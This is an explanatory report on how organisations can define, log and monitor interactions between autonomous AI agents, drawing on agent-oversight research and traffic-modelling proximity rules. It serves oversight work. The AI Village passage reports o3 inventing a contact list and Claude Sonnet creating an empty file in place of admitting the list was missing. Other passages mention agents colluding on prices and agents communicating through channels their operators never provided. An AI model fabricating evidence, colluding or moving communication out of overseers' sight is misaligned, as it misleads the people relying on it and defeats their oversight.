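# Defining and Logging Interactions Between Autonomous AI Agents

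## Why interactions between agents need records of their own

An interaction record is a log entry about one interaction between two or more AI agents. It identifies the agents, what they exchanged or shared, and when. Much of the software that runs agents already keeps a separate log for each one. The people who oversee agents also need interaction records, because agents working in the same systems can cause harm together even if each agent's log looks normal on its own.

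### Agents, deployers and logs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model as input for planning the next one.

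The parties involved with an agent see different parts of its activity. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the deployer as the organisation that runs an agent and serves it to users. A deployer can in principle see everything the agent receives and produces. A tool provider maintains an outside system on which agents act, such as a flight-booking site, and sees only the requests that reach that system. An agent can also start sub-agents to do parts of its task, for instance by calling copies of itself. Each sub-agent can malfunction too, and whoever stops the first agent may also have to stop its sub-agents.

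A log is any stored record of what an agent received, produced or did. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, lists the usual contents: instructions, responses, reasoning, tool calls, tool results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A transcript is the log of one agent's run, in order, including its reasoning if the deployer keeps it.

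### Two purchases and one budget

Suppose that a company has $10,000 left this quarter for office equipment. It runs a purchasing agent, which buys equipment, and a budgeting agent, which tracks the money and renews service contracts. A supplier runs an agent of its own, which quotes prices and takes orders. All three use one spreadsheet: the supplier's agent enters quotes on one sheet, and the company's two agents read and update the remaining balance on another. They also exchange messages, mostly about prices and delivery dates. One morning goes like this:

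| Time | Event | Balance in the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The purchasing agent reads the balance | $10,000 |
| 10:01 | The budgeting agent reads the balance | $10,000 |
| 10:02 | The purchasing agent orders printers for $6,000 | $10,000 |
| 10:03 | The budgeting agent renews a maintenance contract for $7,000 | $10,000 |
| 10:04 | The purchasing agent subtracts its order and enters the result | $4,000 |
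| 10:05 | The budgeting agent subtracts its order and enters the result | $3,000 |

The company has now committed $13,000 against a budget of $10,000, and its spreadsheet shows $3,000 still to spend.

The purchasing agent's log shows a balance of $10,000, a price of $6,000, an order and a correct subtraction. The budgeting agent's log also shows no errors. The supplier's agent has logged two valid orders from a good customer, but that log is on the supplier's computers, where the company's auditor cannot open it. Adding up the two orders reveals the overspending, but finding its cause requires putting the purchasing and budgeting agents' reads and writes into one sequence. That sequence shows that the budgeting agent read the balance before the purchasing agent changed it, then overwrote the change. A record of messages alone would also miss the cause, because the two agents sent each other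 no message about either order.

The company could prevent double spending with a spreadsheet that lets only one agent at a time work on the balance. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, address the more general objection that operators should constrain agents instead of monitoring them. They answer that constraints matter but depend on somebody having predicted the failure, and that monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted. This answer is rather weak for a shared budget, since anyone who keeps accounts can foresee double spending. It is stronger where agents affect each other in ways their operators did not plan.

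That happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies each have a computer and an email account and share a group chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues describe how, in mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that the list was missing, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, for more than eight hours each, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. The log of an agent that joined the search later would contain a real file and a sensible attempt to find its contents, but the origin of the error would be in the logs of o3 and Claude Sonnet.

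Agents can have many contacts through files. For one evaluation run, *Transect*, a 2026 paper on following long evaluations of agents, matched each agent session's recorded file accesses with earlier writes by other sessions. This yielded 922 access records across 131 sessions. Of these records, 346 connected one sub-agent to another. The logs already contained the accesses, but the connections appeared only after this matching.

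*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods widely capture the model calls and tool use of individual agents, but capture interactions across agents less consistently. The review argues that records of an exchange must preserve who took part and how the parties were related, as well as both ends of the exchange. In the printer order, for example, the purchasing agent's log shows an order sent, and the supplier's log shows an order received. Without a shared identifier, such as an order number, an investigator can only guess that the two entries describe the same order.

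Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and reported in August 2026 that firms had several agents but rarely connected them by design. The exceptions were coding products that start sub-agents, and office agents that may interact through shared documents, calendars or code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as it stood at the end of 2025. Six supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, and 12 offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when a user reached a limit.

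### Identifiers, monitoring and activity logs

Chan and colleagues set out three kinds of measure that would let outsiders see where, why, how and by whom agents are used. One is the agent identifier, a mark on an agent's output that shows others that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another computer system. Designers have to choose which outputs carry the mark, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. They can also attach what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which lists information such as the agent's goals and permissions, the tools it can access, and the people behind it. In the equipment case, the supplier could see from an identifier on the printer order that the company's purchasing agent had placed it.

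Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, usually with automated software, so that the deployer or a tool provider can step in. It does not require storing the activity. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools, because the software must decide immediately whether to raise a flag. A monitor that compared each order with the recorded balance would have passed both of the company's purchases. To stop the second purchase, it would have had to add the two agents' orders together.

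Activity logs are stored records of selected inputs and outputs that investigators can examine after an event. Deployers and tool providers can each keep them. Chan and colleagues expect a deployer's log to explain more about the agent's overall behaviour, and a tool provider's log to explain more about the tool's effects. For the overspent budget, the tool provider's log may be more useful because the spreadsheet's host could have every read and write of the balance in one sequence, though without either agent's reasons. Some logs must also be kept after the agent they describe stops running, because harm may appear later or a user may start a new agent that continues the old one's work.

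Chan and colleagues observe that one agent's behaviour may be a problem only in the context of what others do, which is a reason to combine information from several agents in both monitoring and logging. Price collusion, for example, requires more than one seller's agent. One agent that moves money quickly between accounts may do no harm, but a vast number doing so at once could overload a bank's servers or set off a crash. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a monitor use identifiers to work out which agents dealt with each other, compute an indicator of their joint activity, and flag cases where the indicator passes a threshold. For price collusion, the indicator could be the correlation between the agents' price changes. Combined logs could also help researchers model how a malfunction spreads from agent to agent, or find communication that should not be taking place.

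Chan and colleagues did not test these proposals, and they ask for more research into feasibility and side effects before anyone makes them mandatory. The uptake of identifiers since then does not look encouraging. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven published stable browser labels and address ranges that let websites recognise them, and six used labels like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Combining logs is harder still when the agents have different deployers. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation's logs and monitoring stay within that organisation unless the parties build something shared.

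### What a record is for

Dubois and colleagues begin by defining the purpose of an analysis, before anyone assembles or reads a log. For interactions, there is a practical reason to define it even earlier, before logging starts. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with another agent, storing and processing the data would become impractically expensive. The bank has to choose what to log based on what the record is for, because preventing conflicts, debugging a system, detecting harm and assigning responsibility each require different data.

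Preventing a conflict takes little data, but the data must be available before the agent acts. In the equipment case, the agents would have avoided the conflict if the purchasing agent had entered "$6,000, order pending" beside the balance at 10:00 and the budgeting agent had checked for pending orders immediately before placing its own. This doesn't require a record of either agent's reasoning or the messages about delivery dates, and the company could delete the entry once the order had gone through and the balance was correct.

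An engineer who wants to know why a group of agents keeps failing needs much more of the messages' content. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, describes an eight-step calculation divided among eight agents, one step each. Every run failed because of a rounding convention that lay between two agents' steps and was assigned to neither agent. The agents discussed the convention in every run but never settled it. In a log of only senders, receivers and times, this would have looked like healthy coordination. The engineer has to read what the agents wrote and know which agent was responsible for which step. Reid and colleagues would go further and log what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself, so that an investigator can find where an assumption began to be treated as a fact. Their example is a travel request that omits the departure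 airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

Detecting harm that arises from the behaviour of a whole group requires broad records. An investigator looking for price collusion may need only a few numbers from each transaction, but needs them from all the sellers' agents and over a period long enough to show a pattern. The records also need to cover channels that operators did not provide for communication. In two incidents in 2026, one on a wiki and the other an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, agents that their operators had meant to work alone found ways to communicate with each other.

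Assigning responsibility depends above all on knowing which agent acted, on whose instruction and with what permission. Many organisations cannot tell even which agent acted. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports findings from Nudge Security, which sells a product in this area, that agents often work through the account of the employee who set them up. The employer's logs then record the agent's actions under the employee's name, and a reader cannot easily tell them from the employee's own. Wang and colleagues also found that fewer logging methods record permissions than record inputs and outputs.

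Even with complete data, it may not be possible to identify one agent at fault. Reid and colleagues distinguish the question of which agent caused an outcome from the question of which person or organisation answers for that agent. They also describe cases of diffuse causation, in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. The overspent budget is close to such a case, because each agent checked the balance, bought something it had authority to buy, and subtracted correctly. A good record would show both agents and the order of their actions, but it would not be enough to determine who should answer for the missing $3,000. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations assign that accountability in advance to a named role or system owner, so that it does not depend on finding one agent at fault afterwards.

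## Deciding what counts as an interaction

Anyone who logs interactions between agents must first decide which events to record. In the case of the overspent budget, a log of messages would not have shown the conflict. A log of agents reading each other's entries or changing each other's behaviour would not have shown it either, because neither agent read the balance that the other entered that morning, and neither changed what the other did.

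Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message or a file system they both read and write. A list of links shows which agents could interact. An organisation also needs a rule it can apply to logged events to record when two agents did interact. The rule can be based on messages, shared state, influence or joint effects.

### Messages and delegation

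Under the message definition, agent A interacts with agent B when A sends something addressed to B and B receives it. This covers delegation, because an agent that hands over a task has to send instructions, even to an agent it has just started. The record needs the sender, the recipient, the time and an identifier that matches the sent entry with the received one. The software that carries the messages can often supply these, so this is probably the easiest definition to apply.

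A definition that counts every message between agents as an interaction includes many unimportant events. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) sorts what one agent can receive from another into notifications, instructions, requested information, feedback and availability updates. An agent that reports "busy" or "available" every few seconds would soon fill the log with these updates. The definition also counts messages that the recipient ignores.

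Defining an interaction as a message between agents leaves out important cases. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) lists ways in which agents deal with each other, among them dispatching a task to a sub-agent, receiving feedback and debating towards a better answer. It also includes observing a peer's choice before making one's own and overriding a peer's decision, either of which an agent can do without sending the peer anything.

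### Shared state

Under the shared-state definition, two agents interact when one reads something the other wrote, or when both use the same limited resource, so that what one takes is unavailable to the other. The overspent budget counts as an interaction because the money was limited. A definition that covered only reading and writing would exclude it.

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The term comes from the study of termites. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of a foraging ant that lays a scent trail on its way back to the nest, which later ants follow and strengthen. Its examples for agents built on language models are shared documents, code repositories, comments on shared files, and task queues. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) divides the process into four parts, based on the work of the theorist Francis Heylighen: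 an agent that acts, a medium that keeps traces, the trace itself, and a rule that links traces to later actions. In the double-spending case, an "order pending" entry in the spreadsheet could have prevented the second purchase. The spreadsheet would have been the medium, the entry the trace, and the rule an instruction to the budgeting agent to look for such entries before buying.

A trace can be unfinished work as well as a note. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* distinguishes marks that carry information, such as an ant's scent, from unfinished work that prompts another to continue it, such as a half-built column in a termite nest. An agent that finds half a report in a shared folder and completes it has responded to a trace, but searching the folder for comments or instructions would find nothing. The record therefore has to cover reads and writes of the shared material, including the agent, the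 time and the version each reader saw. For a limited resource, it also needs the amount available and the amount each agent used.

Agents can interact in this way even if nobody tells them that other agents are present. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for intermediate results, which the instructions presented as each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents each had half of one calculation and needed the other's half to finish. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model, agents read each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs. When the researchers removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", agents did so in 1 of 50. They looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but not after a partner had written to it. Across all the models tested,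 agents that could see another agent's entry read it in 493 of 501 runs. A map of shared resources would have been the same with and without the instruction, so it could not have shown whether the agents interacted.

Abrahamsson and colleagues counted a read as an interaction between agents whenever a different agent had written the current value. This rule also counted accidental overwrites. In one run, two agents with separate tasks both saved their results under the name "eighth_term", and the later entry replaced the earlier one. The first agent then read 77 where it had saved 52, noted that the value was wrong, and submitted 52. The rule counted that read as an interaction, although neither agent needed anything from the other. It would also count an agent opening a staff handbook after another agent had corrected a typo in it.

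The definition also misses interactions when agents exchange information in a place that nobody logs. Operators may not expect agents to communicate there. In one of the 2026 incidents, for example, agents used a store of software packages as a message board.

### Influence

Under the influence definition, A interacts with B when A's action changes what B does. The test is counterfactual. It compares what B did with what B would have done if A had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same. Agents built on language models can respond differently to the same input, so the comparison has to be between probabilities:

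$$P(b \mid do(a), s) \neq P(b \mid do(a'), s)$$

Here b is B's action, a is A's action, a′ is a stated alternative to a, such as doing nothing, and s is the rest of the situation. The notation do(a) means that an experimenter makes A take action a instead of waiting for A to take it. If the two probabilities differ, A's action influenced B's.

Abrahamsson and colleagues ran such a test by giving each agent a private store with the same commands, which removed only the sharing. In two separately built versions of the experiment, both partners gave the right answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs with the shared store, and in none with private stores. The shared entries had therefore changed the answers. Abrahamsson and colleagues also borrow a distinction from Lowe and colleagues between signalling, in which a message carries information about its sender, and listening, which alone counts as influence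 because the message changes what its receiver does.

Anyone who applies this definition has to specify which part of an agent's behaviour counts. The agent that read 77 still submitted 52, so the other agent's entry did not influence its answer, but the entry did lead it to write a remark about a wrong value. Almost any change to a language model's input can alter some of its wording, so a rule that counted every such change would make nearly all contact between agents an interaction.

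A message's effect can also differ greatly from its content. *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (2026) connected two copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, so that one sent messages and ignored the replies. About a quarter of the receiver's behaviour shifted to a type that the sender almost never showed, well outside the receiver's range when it ran alone. A reviewer would find hardly any of that behaviour in the messages, but could detect the influence by comparing the receiver with a copy running alone.

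The influence definition excludes the overspent budget because the budgeting agent would have renewed the maintenance contract even if the purchasing agent had bought nothing. It also excludes an invitation to collude if the recipient was going to raise its price anyway, although a regulator would want to know about the invitation.

A deployer can repeat a run in a test environment, but it can't repeat last Tuesday's market with one seller removed. Investigators who have only logs can use a statistical stand-in. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, derived a measure called transfer entropy, which shows how much one process's past helps to predict another's next step when the other's own past is already known. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), a review, gives its simplest form, in which Y is the possible source of influence and X the possible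 receiver:

$$T_{Y \to X} = H(X_{t+1} \mid X_t) - H(X_{t+1} \mid X_t, Y_t)$$

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about X's next step when an analyst knows X's current step, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the analyst also knows Y's current step. If knowing Y's step doesn't reduce the uncertainty, the result is zero. Unlike a plain correlation, transfer entropy can differ between the two directions. An analyst could compute it both ways on the price changes of two sellers' agents to see whether one appears to follow the other.

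A common cause can produce the same result as influence. Suppose a price feed moves up or down at random each minute. Agent Y copies each move one minute later, agent X copies it two minutes later, and neither can see the other. Y's current move then always matches X's next move. Knowing Y's move reduces the uncertainty about X's next move from 1 bit to zero, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is 1 bit, the highest possible value for a choice between two moves. The transfer entropy from X to Y is zero. An analyst who had only the two agents' logs would conclude that Y leads X.

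To account for a known common cause, Schreiber includes it in what the analyst already knows when computing both uncertainties. In the example, including the feed's move from two minutes before X's step brings the result to zero. This works only if the analyst knows about the feed and has its history. Schreiber's data from a sleeping patient showed more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, but he cautioned that both could be responding to some outside trigger. The model that agents run on may also be a common cause, and it appears in no data feed. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a reconstruction of the wiki incident, notes that apparent coordination could instead be similar behaviour by agents on a shared model.

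*Information Flows?* (2015) argues from simple examples that transfer entropy does not measure the flow of information, because it attributes to a source influence that cannot be located there. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) accepts it as a measure of transfer only if the source is among the causes of the receiver's behaviour. It therefore seems best to first check, from messages and file accesses, whether X could have learned what Y did. If so, a high transfer entropy can be a reason to examine that pair of agents, but it is not enough to record an interaction.

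### Joint effect

Under the joint-effect definition, a group of agents interacts when their actions together cause a harm that none would have caused alone, even if no agent affected another. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in an agent's specification can appear in every copy of the agent, so that a whole population fails in the same way. Chan and colleagues similarly note that agents built on the same model may have the same weaknesses.

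To apply this definition, an investigator needs to know the relevant actions of all the agents concerned, whoever deploys them, and measure their total effect. It also helps to know each agent's model and instructions. The definition leaves out contacts that have no effect, such as an offer to collude that the other agent refuses. It can also include agents with very little connection to the problem. If a hundred agents each book a seat on the same train, a person who then cannot get a seat is harmed by their joint effect, even though each booking went through correctly.

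It is debatable whether a joint effect counts as an interaction. Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one whose agents can affect what each other does or knows, which excludes agents with no link between them. A joint effect also has no sender or pair of agents to record. The practical reason to include joint effects is that someone who watches only for contact between agents would miss the harm. One entry for the whole group, with the total effect and the number of agents, would be enough.

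### Six cases

The table applies the four definitions to six cases. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents. The auction is open, so each bidder sees the highest bid so far. "No" under joint effect means the case as described involves no combined harm.

| Case | Message | Shared state | Influence | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator assigns work to an agent | Yes | Only if the assignment goes through a shared file or queue | Yes, if the agent acts on it | No |
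| An agent leaves a note in a file, and another reads it an hour later | No, unless the note is addressed to the reader | Yes | Only if the note changes what the reader does | No |
| Two agents bid in one auction | No | Yes, because only one can have the item | Yes, if one raises its bid in response to the other | No |
| Two agents copy the same web page | No | No, if someone else wrote the page | No | Only if the two copies together cause harm |
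| An agent starts a sub-agent | Yes | Only if they share something such as files or a budget | Yes | No |
| Many agents on one model sell at once | No | Yes, if there are too few buyers | Not for the first sales | Yes |

Two agents that copy the same web page can cause harm without any contact between them. If the page contains an error, a reader may take the two copies as independent confirmation of it. An analysis using transfer entropy might also falsely indicate that one agent had followed the other.

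If influence is the criterion, starting a sub-agent almost automatically counts as an interaction, because the sub-agent would have done nothing if the parent agent had not started it. The record should therefore name the parent agent even if the two never exchange another message.

The first agents sell independently because the same model leads them to the same decision. Their sales lower the price, and other agents see the lower price and sell too. From then on, the agents influence each other through shared state. Chan and colleagues mention the 2010 flash crash, a sudden fall in share prices, as an example of trading algorithms caught in such a feedback loop. An investigator who looked only for influence would find out how the selling spread but miss the independent sales that started it.

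### The unit of counting

Two people who agree on a definition can still count different numbers of interactions in the same log. They may count single events, exchanges (a message and its reply), episodes (a connected series of events), or relations between pairs of agents. A negotiation of ten messages, alternating between two agents, is ten events, five exchanges, or one episode. If the same agents negotiate this way once a day for 20 days, the total is 200 events, 100 exchanges, 20 episodes, or one relation.

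This affects any rate an organisation reports. Suppose one message in one of those 20 negotiations proposes fixing prices. The proposal appears in 0.5% of messages, 5% of negotiations and 100% of relations. All three figures are correct, but they would give a board of directors very different impressions.

Single events are needed to work out who acted first, and exchanges make unanswered requests easy to find. Episodes suit harms that take several steps, such as a negotiation that ends in an improper deal. Relations suit patterns that develop over weeks, but a record kept only at that level would lose the order of events.

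An episode needs a rule for where it begins and ends. In *Data-driven Exploration of Mobility Interaction Patterns*, Galatolo and Nanni (2025) set such a rule for cars and pedestrians. They treat closeness only as a chance to interact, then look for behaviour that meets a condition, such as one car following another. An event lasts for as long as the condition holds without a break, so a car that follows another for a minute produces one event rather than one per measurement. They allow a gap of a single measurement, and they count a pattern of several events only if it lasts for a minimum time. A record of agents' negotiations could use the same approach, with limits suited to how quickly the agents reply.

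The choice matters more for groups. If 1,000 agents sell at once, counting by pairs gives 499,500 interactions and counting by group gives one. Abrahamsson and colleagues count by run. In the run with the two "eighth_term" entries, agents read each other's values three times: twice when the partners exchanged their halves of the calculation, and once by accident. The run counts once, and would have counted even if only the accidental read had occurred. Counting by run is therefore acceptable for measuring how often any information crosses between agents, but not for measuring how often they cooperate.

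### Goals, resources and shared models

The definitions describe how agents come into contact, but not which contacts are likely to cause trouble. Multi-agent theorists in the 1990s classified situations by whether the agents' goals were compatible, whether resources were sufficient, and whether each agent had the skills to do its task alone. Two goals are incompatible if achieving one rules out achieving the other.

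Agents with compatible goals and enough resources and skills are independent. If they lack only skills, they can collaborate by dividing up the work. If they lack only resources, they get in each other's way, like cars on a crowded road. If they lack both, they have to coordinate closely while they collaborate. Agents with incompatible goals compete, alone if they have enough skills and in teams if they don't. If resources are short, the competition becomes a conflict over them.

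The classification helps find trouble in advance. Buying printers and renewing a maintenance contract are compatible goals, but the company did not have enough money for both. Anyone who had noticed this would have known to record how the two agents used the money.

The older theory set independent agents aside as a case without real interaction. Recent work on risk finds that they can also cause harm, because agents that never meet can fail together if they run on the same model or specification. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a 2025 taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues that names miscoordination, conflict and collusion as ways for groups of agents to fail. The taxonomy also lists emergent agency as a risk factor, meaning that a group may develop goals or abilities that its members lack. Cooperation also looks less benign, because colluding agents may have compatible goals, enough resources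 and excellent coordination while harming their customers. Checking only whether the agents' goals conflict would miss collusion, so the check has to include people outside the group.

### From the harm to the definition

It is uncertain whether any standard or law of 2025 or 2026 defines an interaction between agents, so an organisation should expect to write its own definition. In the United States, standards work on agents was at an early stage. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) announced in February that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun a programme on agent standards, open-source protocols, and research into security and identity. The National Law Review described a related request for information on agent security and a related concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, with deadlines in March and April.

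The most practical way to choose is to start from the harm and take the narrowest definition that includes it. The four definitions overlap without forming a scale from narrow to broad, so "narrowest" here means the one that produces the fewest records. For the company with the shared budget, the choice could go as follows:

1. State the harm in terms that a log can show. "Orders charged to the budget exceed the balance" is specific enough, whereas "the agents work badly together" is not.
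2. List the ways in which agents could cause it, and reject any definition that leaves one out. The company can reject messages and influence, because two agents can overspend without either.
3. Compare the definitions that remain, and limit the chosen one to what matters for the harm. Shared state and joint effect would both include the overspending. Shared state needs only the balance and the orders charged to it, and the company can leave out the rest of the spreadsheet.
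4. Choose the unit. Each order should be an event, because the sequence matters, but the company has to add up all the orders in a quarter to see whether they exceed the budget.
5. Try the rule on a case that should count and one that should not. It should count the printer order and the maintenance contract as an interaction, but not two agents looking up the same delivery date.

Other harms require other definitions. If sellers' agents can follow each other's published prices, they can collude without exchanging messages, so for price collusion an interaction has to be defined as one agent influencing another, with those prices as the main data. For a market crash caused by many copies of one model, it has to be defined by the copies' combined effect. Some rules will also need a numerical limit, such as how soon after one agent writes a note another must read it for the reading to count.

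A narrow definition tends to miss interactions that cause harms nobody has thought of. An organisation can reduce this problem by keeping its logs of messages and file accesses for longer than the chosen definition requires. If agents turn out to have communicated through an unexpected channel, investigators can apply a wider definition to the same logs.

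## Setting proximity rules and thresholds

Some definitions of interaction need a proximity rule, which is a numerical limit on how close agents must be in space, in time or in the resources they use to count as interacting. A threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which an organisation treats an event differently, for example by storing it.

The most detailed proximity rules come from research on predicting how vehicles and pedestrians will move. Researchers in this field use "agent" for anything that steers itself, including human drivers and pedestrians. Their work is also useful for software agents, because many of the rules are designed to correct the errors of a simple distance limit.

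### Rules for agents that move

The simplest rule counts two agents as interacting if they are within a set distance of each other at one moment. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober, 2025) describes this rule as one of the most common. The rule includes two cars that pass in opposite lanes without affecting each other, and it misses two cars that are far apart but heading for the same junction.

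Bhattacharyya, Huang and Czarnecki (2024), in *SSL-Interactions*, compared whole paths instead. They took recorded traffic scenes and looked at where each vehicle went over three seconds. Two vehicles passed the first test if any point on one path lay within 5 m of any point on the other:

$$d_{ij} = \min_{t_1,\,t_2} |p_i(t_1) - p_j(t_2)| < 5 \text{ m}$$

Here p_i(t₁) is the position of vehicle i at time t₁, and p_j(t₂) is the position of vehicle j at time t₂. The two times can differ, so two cars that cross a junction two seconds apart pass the test even if they are never within 5 m of each other.

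Bhattacharyya and colleagues then filtered the pairs by what the driver under study was about to do. They removed oncoming vehicles when the driver was going straight, because vehicles in another lane were unlikely to affect the driver, but kept them when the driver was turning left and had to cross their path. This left 93,200 of the 205,942 training scenes.

A rule can also limit the time between the two positions. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Estimating Scenario Generalization in Crowd Motion Prediction* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses such a rule as a baseline for its method, adapted from 2013 work by Berseth and colleagues. The baseline plans each person's shortest path, estimates when the person will reach each point on it, and counts every pair of points within 1.6 m and 1 second of each other.

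The baseline gave two people walking side by side a score of 33 and two people walking straight at each other a score of 1, although only the second pair had to step aside. The first pair scored higher because they stayed close for longer and the rule counted every pair of points. Counting each unbroken period of closeness once, as Galatolo and Nanni do with their events, would remove this difference but still not show which pair had to react.

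Qiao and colleagues' own method compares the path a person takes among others with the path the same person would take alone. It then measures how much the others' movements reduce the uncertainty about that person's path. The two pairs scored in the expected order but close together, with 1.815 for the side-by-side walkers and 1.965 for the head-on pair. The method required 300 simulations of each scene, which would be expensive for agents built on large language models.

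*RoadTrack* (Chandra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) adds a minimum time to the distance threshold. It tracks road users in video of dense traffic, where almost everyone is close to somebody. It assumes that one road user intends to interact with another after staying within a set "social distance" for the minimum time. It then checks whether the first can steer towards the second without a third blocking the way. This rule suits interactions such as a cyclist riding alongside a car or a passenger boarding a bus. The minimum time removes chance encounters, but it could also remove two people who walk straight at each other, since they are close only briefly.

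Some rules also give an interaction a direction. *FJMP* (Rowe, Ethier and colleagues, 2022) counts two vehicles as interacting if they reach a point within a set time of each other and would have collided there had they arrived together. It calls the vehicle that got there first the influencer and the other the reactor.

A rule based on the paths agents actually took can miss an agent that gave way. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb to cross a road never crosses a car's path, even though the cars made the pedestrian wait. Mészáros and colleagues therefore check whether the paths would have crossed if the two agents had ignored each other. They keep the shape of each recorded path but raise any slow part to the average speed for that type of road user, or to the agent's own earlier speed if that was higher. If the adjusted paths cross, they count the pair as interacting, and the influencer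 is whichever agent actually reached the crossing point first.

To compare the rules, Mészáros and colleagues built each one into the same prediction model and tested it on four traffic datasets. No rule was best on all four. The hypothetical crossing rule did well on the most crowded dataset, but so did a version of the model that assumed no interactions. The version that had to find interactions without a rule generally did worst. These results measure how much a rule helps to predict movement, which is only indirect evidence that it identifies interactions correctly. The predictions were about as good even when the researchers reversed the direction of every influence.

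Researchers still use plain proximity to describe whole scenes. In *FactorJEPA*, Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues (2026) define "interaction pressure" as the density of pairs that are close together, and use it to characterise street video from 22 Indian cities. To model particular pairs, they rate each pair's interaction strength on a continuous scale instead of as a yes or no. They also warn that a model may treat the appearance of a crowd alone as a sign of interaction.

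### Predicting the closest approach

An analyst can apply a rule about recorded paths only after the agents have moved. To act before two agents meet, a monitor has to predict how close they will come. A simple method, also used to keep aircraft apart, assumes that both agents keep their current speed and direction.

Let r be the position of agent B relative to agent A, and w the velocity of B relative to A. After t seconds their relative position is r + tw, and the square of the distance between them is

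$$|r + t w|^2 = |r|^2 + 2t\,(r \cdot w) + t^2 |w|^2$$

The distance is smallest where the slope of this expression is zero, which means 2(r·w) + 2t|w|² = 0. Solving for t gives the time of closest approach, t\*. Putting t\* back into the relative position gives the distance at that time, d\*:

$$t^* = -\frac{r \cdot w}{|w|^2}, \qquad d^* = |r + t^* w|$$

Suppose B is 40 m ahead of A and 3 m to one side, so r = (40, 3) m, and the gap ahead is closing at 10 m/s, so w = (−10, 0) m/s. Then r·w = −400 and |w|² = 100, which gives t\* = 4 seconds. The relative position at that time is (0, 3) m, so d\* = 3 m. Under limits of 5 seconds and 5 m, the pair counts even though the agents are now about 40 m apart, but it wouldn't if the time limit were 3 seconds, because the closest approach is 4 seconds away.

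A negative t\* means the agents are already moving apart, so the monitor should use their present distance. If w is zero, the distance never changes and the formula would divide by zero.

A strict time limit can also wrongly exclude a pair. Two agents that are 34 m apart and heading straight for each other at a combined 10 m/s will meet after 3.4 seconds. A 3-second limit on t\* would exclude them, although they will be only 4 m apart after 3 seconds. The monitor should instead use the smallest distance between the agents at any time from now until the limit.

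The closest-approach rule and the path rule can give different results for the same pair. Suppose one car leaves a junction at 10 m/s while another, 25 m away on a side road, approaches at the same speed. Both cars pass through the same point, 2.5 seconds apart, so the 5 m path rule counts them as interacting. A closest-approach rule with a 5 m limit does not, because they never come closer than 17.7 m. A monitor that has to prevent collisions would use the closest approach, while an analyst who wants to know whether one driver waited for the other would prefer the path rule.

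### From metres to shared resources

For software agents, distance becomes use of the same file, page, account or tool within a time window. If agent A used resource x at time t_A and agent B used it at time t_B, the pair counts when

$$|t_A - t_B| \leq W$$

where W is the length of the window. Most of the refinements for moving agents have a counterpart:

| Rule for moving agents | Counterpart for software agents |
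|---|---|
| Positions within a set distance | Use of the same resource within a time window |
| Closeness for a minimum time | Repeated use of the same resource |
| Removing oncoming traffic when the driver goes straight on | Removing pairs in which both agents only read, unless the resource is limited |
| Who reached the crossing point first | Who wrote before the other read |
| Paths that would have crossed | Attempts that an agent gave up because the resource was taken |

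The case in the last row is easy to miss in a log. If one agent books the only meeting room for 2 p.m. and another finds it taken and chooses 4 p.m., the calendar shows two bookings that don't overlap, even though the first changed the second agent's plan. To capture this, the log has to include refused and abandoned attempts.

In their work on cars and pedestrians, Galatolo and Nanni count another agent as a neighbour only if it is within a set distance and no third agent blocks the line between them. The software equivalent of a clear line of sight is permission. Two agents that use the same account system may not be able to see each other's entries, and then neither can learn anything from the other through that system.

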